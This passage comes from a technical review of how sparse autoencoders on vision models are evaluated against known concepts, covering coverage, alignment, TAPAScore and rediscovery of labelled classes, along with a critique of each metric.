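Suppose the concept direction is $(1, 0)$ and the SAE's directions are $(0.5, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, -0.87)$, each 60° away from it. Adding them gives $(1, 0)$, so without the penalty the coverage is 1 even though neither latent resembles the concept. With only one latent, coverage would be 0.25. If the concept direction were $(-1, 0)$ instead, neither latent could contribute and coverage would be 0.

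Coverage can also be low for a correct SAE. The rows of $W_c$ are directions for detecting concepts, while the SAE's directions are for rebuilding activations, and the two can differ. In the earlier example of a concept mixed with formality, the concept lay along $(1, 0)$ and formality along $(1, 1)$, but the perfect detector was $(1, -1)$. Rebuilding the detector from the concept and formality directions requires a negative weight on formality, so an SAE with exactly those two latents would have a coverage of 0.5.

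Because coverage does not show whether individual latents match concepts, Rocchi and colleagues add several other measures:

- *Alignment* is the correlation of each SAE latent with its most similar concepts, averaged over all latents. They compute it for directions and for activations across images, and then average the two.
- $R^2$ measures how well a linear regression on all the latents predicts the bottleneck model's concept scores.
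- F1 compares the 20 most active concepts on an image with the concepts matched to the 20 most active latents.

As a check, they compared trained TopK SAEs with randomly initialised ones. Two of the six comparisons are shown here.

| Network and images | SAE | Coverage | $R^2$ | F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | Trained | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.092 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | Random | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
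| DINOv2, ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.151 | 0.353 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.048 | 0.164 |

The random SAEs had higher coverage in all six comparisons. Rocchi and colleagues explain that random directions are more spread out than learned ones, so their cone is larger. In high dimensions, the cone almost certainly fills the entire space once there are well over twice as many random directions as dimensions. Every concept is then inside it, and only the sparsity penalty keeps coverage below 1. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found human concepts.

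The alignment score has the opposite weakness, because it averages over latents instead of concepts. Suppose an SAE with 4,096 latents has a perfect match for each of the 168 bird attributes, and its other latents have an average correlation of 0.05 with the attributes. Its score would be

$$\frac{168 \times 1 + 3{,}928 \times 0.05}{4{,}096} = 0.09.$$

The trained SAE on CUB scored about the same, so a score at this level could come from either a nearly perfect dictionary with many extra concepts or a poor one. Averaging over concepts would suit a partial reference better.

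### The effects of sparsity and dictionary size

These weaknesses matter for the study's practical advice. The next table shows how the results for ResNet-50 on CUB changed with the number of latents when about 0.5% of them were active at a time.

| Latents | Latents per dimension | Coverage | $R^2$ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.107 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.091 |
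| 8,192 | 4 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.080 |
| 16,384 | 8 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

Rocchi and colleagues recommend about two latents per dimension, arguing that coverage levels off beyond this point while alignment keeps falling. But coverage more than doubles between two and four latents per dimension, and on ImageNet it rises from 0.17 to 0.71. Much of this growth could come from the geometry of large dictionaries. The perfect $R^2$ values are also suspicious, because CUB has fewer than 12,000 photographs and a regression on 8,192 or more latents has enough parameters to fit most of them regardless of what the latents represent.

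Allowing more latents to be active had a similar effect. With 8,192 latents, raising the target share of active latents from 0.12% to 10% increased coverage on CUB from 0.15 to 0.84 but lowered the alignment of directions from 0.074 to 0.062. The paper describes F1 as improving with denser codes, but F1 fell from 0.099 to 0.074 on CUB and was flat or fell in most other settings. The recommended middle range, printed as 0.01–0.05%, fits the reported results only if those figures are fractions, equivalent to 1–5% of latents.

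### Bird attributes and edited photographs

Klotz and colleagues compare latents directly with human annotations, without a bottleneck model. They count a latent as firing when its activation is above zero. So that an SAE isn't penalised for splitting a concept, they allow up to three latents to represent one attribute and count the attribute as detected if any of them fires.

Their method selects latents that complement one another. Suppose six photographs show a striped belly. Latent A fires on photographs 1 to 4, latent B on 2 to 4 and latent C on 5 and 6, and none of them fires on other photographs. Their F1 scores are 0.80, 0.67 and 0.50. The method starts with A, removes the photographs A covers, and picks the latent that best matches the rest, which is C. Together, A and C have an F1 of 1, whereas the two latents with the highest individual scores, A and B, would miss photographs 5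 and 6. The search stops when another latent would not improve the result.

A good match can be misleading. If most of the birds with striped bellies in the collection belong to a few species, a latent for those species will match the attribute, much as a probe can rely on a correlated concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of photographs that differ in only one respect. For birds, an image generator edited one attribute, such as changing a solid breast to a spotted one, and kept the pose and background the same. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the generator removed every instance of one type of object. They checked the results with a classifier and by hand.

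If latents represent an attribute, they should switch on when the edit adds it and off when the edit removes it. Let $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ be the share of pairs in which the latents for the added attribute switch on, minus the share in which they switch off, and let $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ be the same quantity for the removed attribute. The *TAPAScore* is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\mathrm{add}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}.$$

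For example, if the latents for "spotted" switch on in 30 of 100 pairs and off in 5, $\Delta_{\mathrm{add}}$ is 0.25. If the latents for "solid" switch off in 20 pairs and on in 5, $\Delta_{\mathrm{rem}}$ is −0.15 and the score is 0.40. A perfect set of latents would score 2, or 1 on COCO, where the edits only remove objects. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

The researchers trained four kinds of SAE with 128 to 4,096 latents on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs matched the annotations better as they grew, up to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then dropped sharply. On COCO, all four kinds matched the annotations better as they grew, up to about 512 to 1,024 latents. TAPAScore rose at first but then declined for every kind except Matryoshka, which scored highest at 2,048 latents.

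Klotz and colleagues conclude that overly large dictionaries can become less interpretable and recommend moderate sizes. However, the latents in a large dictionary may instead be more specific than the labels. A latent for the spotted breast of a particular species would match some of the annotations, but it would not respond when the generator puts spots on a different bird. Such a latent might still be a good description of what the network represents. The researchers acknowledge that the quality and level of detail of the annotations limit how well any SAE can match them. More detailed labels, such as combinations of attribute and species, could show whether the large dictionaries had lost the concepts or divided them more finely.

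### Finding classes that the SAE never saw labelled

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) use known concepts to test whether SAEs could help scientists find unknown ones. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on ImageNet activations from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. They then tested the SAEs on ADE20K, a different image set in which people had labelled every region as a wall, person, toilet or one of many other classes. The SAEs' training had not used these labels.

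For each of 151 classes, the researchers chose the latent that best predicted which patches of an image belonged to the class. They measured its *average precision* by ranking the patches from strongest to weakest activation and averaging the precision at each correct patch. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of patches that belong to the class, which is very low for rare objects. The last column shows the share of classes with an average precision of at least 0.3.

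| Method | Mean average precision | Classes found |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-means clustering | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.319 | 40.5% |
| Matryoshka SAE with TopK | 0.389 | 57.6% |

The best SAE found about 87 of the 151 classes at a fairly lenient threshold of 0.3, many more than the older unsupervised methods. The comparison has no probe trained on the whole activation, so it doesn't show whether the SAE missed the rest because of its own limits or because DINOv3 represents them poorly.

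With activations from Perception Encoder, another Meta network, the same kind of SAE found only 9.2% of the classes, although it reconstructed the activations better. Beattie and colleagues suggest that training Perception Encoder to match images with text makes its activations harder to split into sparse concepts. But without linear probes on both networks, we can't rule out that Perception Encoder simply represents the classes less well.

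The researchers repeated the test on photographs of fish, in which people had marked ten body parts. The SAE found seven of the ten, with a mean average precision of 0.543. Parts that covered more of the images were easier to find than rare ones.

Their last experiment comes closest to a real search. Some *Heliconius* butterflies of different species look almost identical, and biologists tell them apart by small differences in wing pattern. The researchers ranked latents by how well they separated two such lookalikes, using

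$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,|\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5|,$$

so that a latent scores highly whichever of the two butterflies it responds to. The method had labels for the butterflies but none for their wing traits. A biologist among the authors then examined the five highest-ranked latents for each of three pairs. The top latent corresponded to a known diagnostic trait every time, as did 60–100% of the top five. One latent also exposed an error in the collection, because the image labelled *melpomene* on which it fired most strongly was really a mislabelled *erato*.

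### Should known concepts decide the matter?

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that the poor results of SAEs as probes and steering tools have limited relevance to discovery and "need not dissuade researchers" from using SAEs for it. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a known concept and wants to detect or change it, whereas the goal of discovery is to find the concept. SAEs might, for instance, find an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions or one that predicts a health outcome.

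This is convincing as an argument about tools, because a probe needs labels and so can't compete with an SAE at finding a concept that nobody has labelled. But Peng and colleagues do not claim that known concepts are useless as a *test* of SAEs, and it would be hard to do without them. Beattie and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for a new scientific finding, so they hide known concepts from the SAE and see whether it finds them. They cite Peng and colleagues in support of this approach.

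Researchers disagree over how much an SAE's failure on known concepts reveals. In an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied to the forum LessWrong, a researcher who had reported negative results for SAE probes said that finding "unknown unknowns" remained promising, but that SAEs should have done better at probing if they broke activations down completely into clear concepts, as originally hoped. Marks disagreed that sparse probing tests this hope. Feature splitting supports his doubts, since an SAE that divides a concept into two clear ones scores worse when the probe can use only one latent. Absorption is more worrying, because it leaves gaps that someone exploring a latent would not notice.

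However, discovery limits how different a useful dictionary can be. Beattie and colleagues score latents one at a time because people browsing a dictionary have to understand them one at a time. An SAE that spreads every familiar concept over 50 latents may describe the network as accurately as any other, but a biologist would have trouble learning anything from it.

How well a rediscovery rate predicts the discovery of new concepts depends on which concepts people have labelled. People tend to label things that are common, easy to see and easy to name, so the 151 classes are probably not a random sample of everything that DINOv3 represents. If they were, we could expect the SAE to find roughly 58% of the unknown concepts too. But the fish results suggest that SAEs do worse on rare concepts, and a trait that biologists have missed for decades is likely to be rare or subtle, so the rate for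 unknown concepts could be much lower.

Once someone notices an unlabelled concept in a latent, they can check it by labelling new examples, training a probe and editing images to see whether the latent responds. This could settle whether the butterfly latents that matched no known trait represent something new or just noise. These checks can only confirm what the SAE has found, so estimating what it has missed still requires concepts that are known to be present.

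The tests on ADE20K and fish hid the labels from the SAE but then used them to choose the latents. So they don't show what a person without labels would have found, and neither does the search by label in *AXBENCH*. A stricter test would hide the labels from the researcher too. Someone unfamiliar with the classes would examine the SAE, list the concepts they found, and only then compare the list with the labels.
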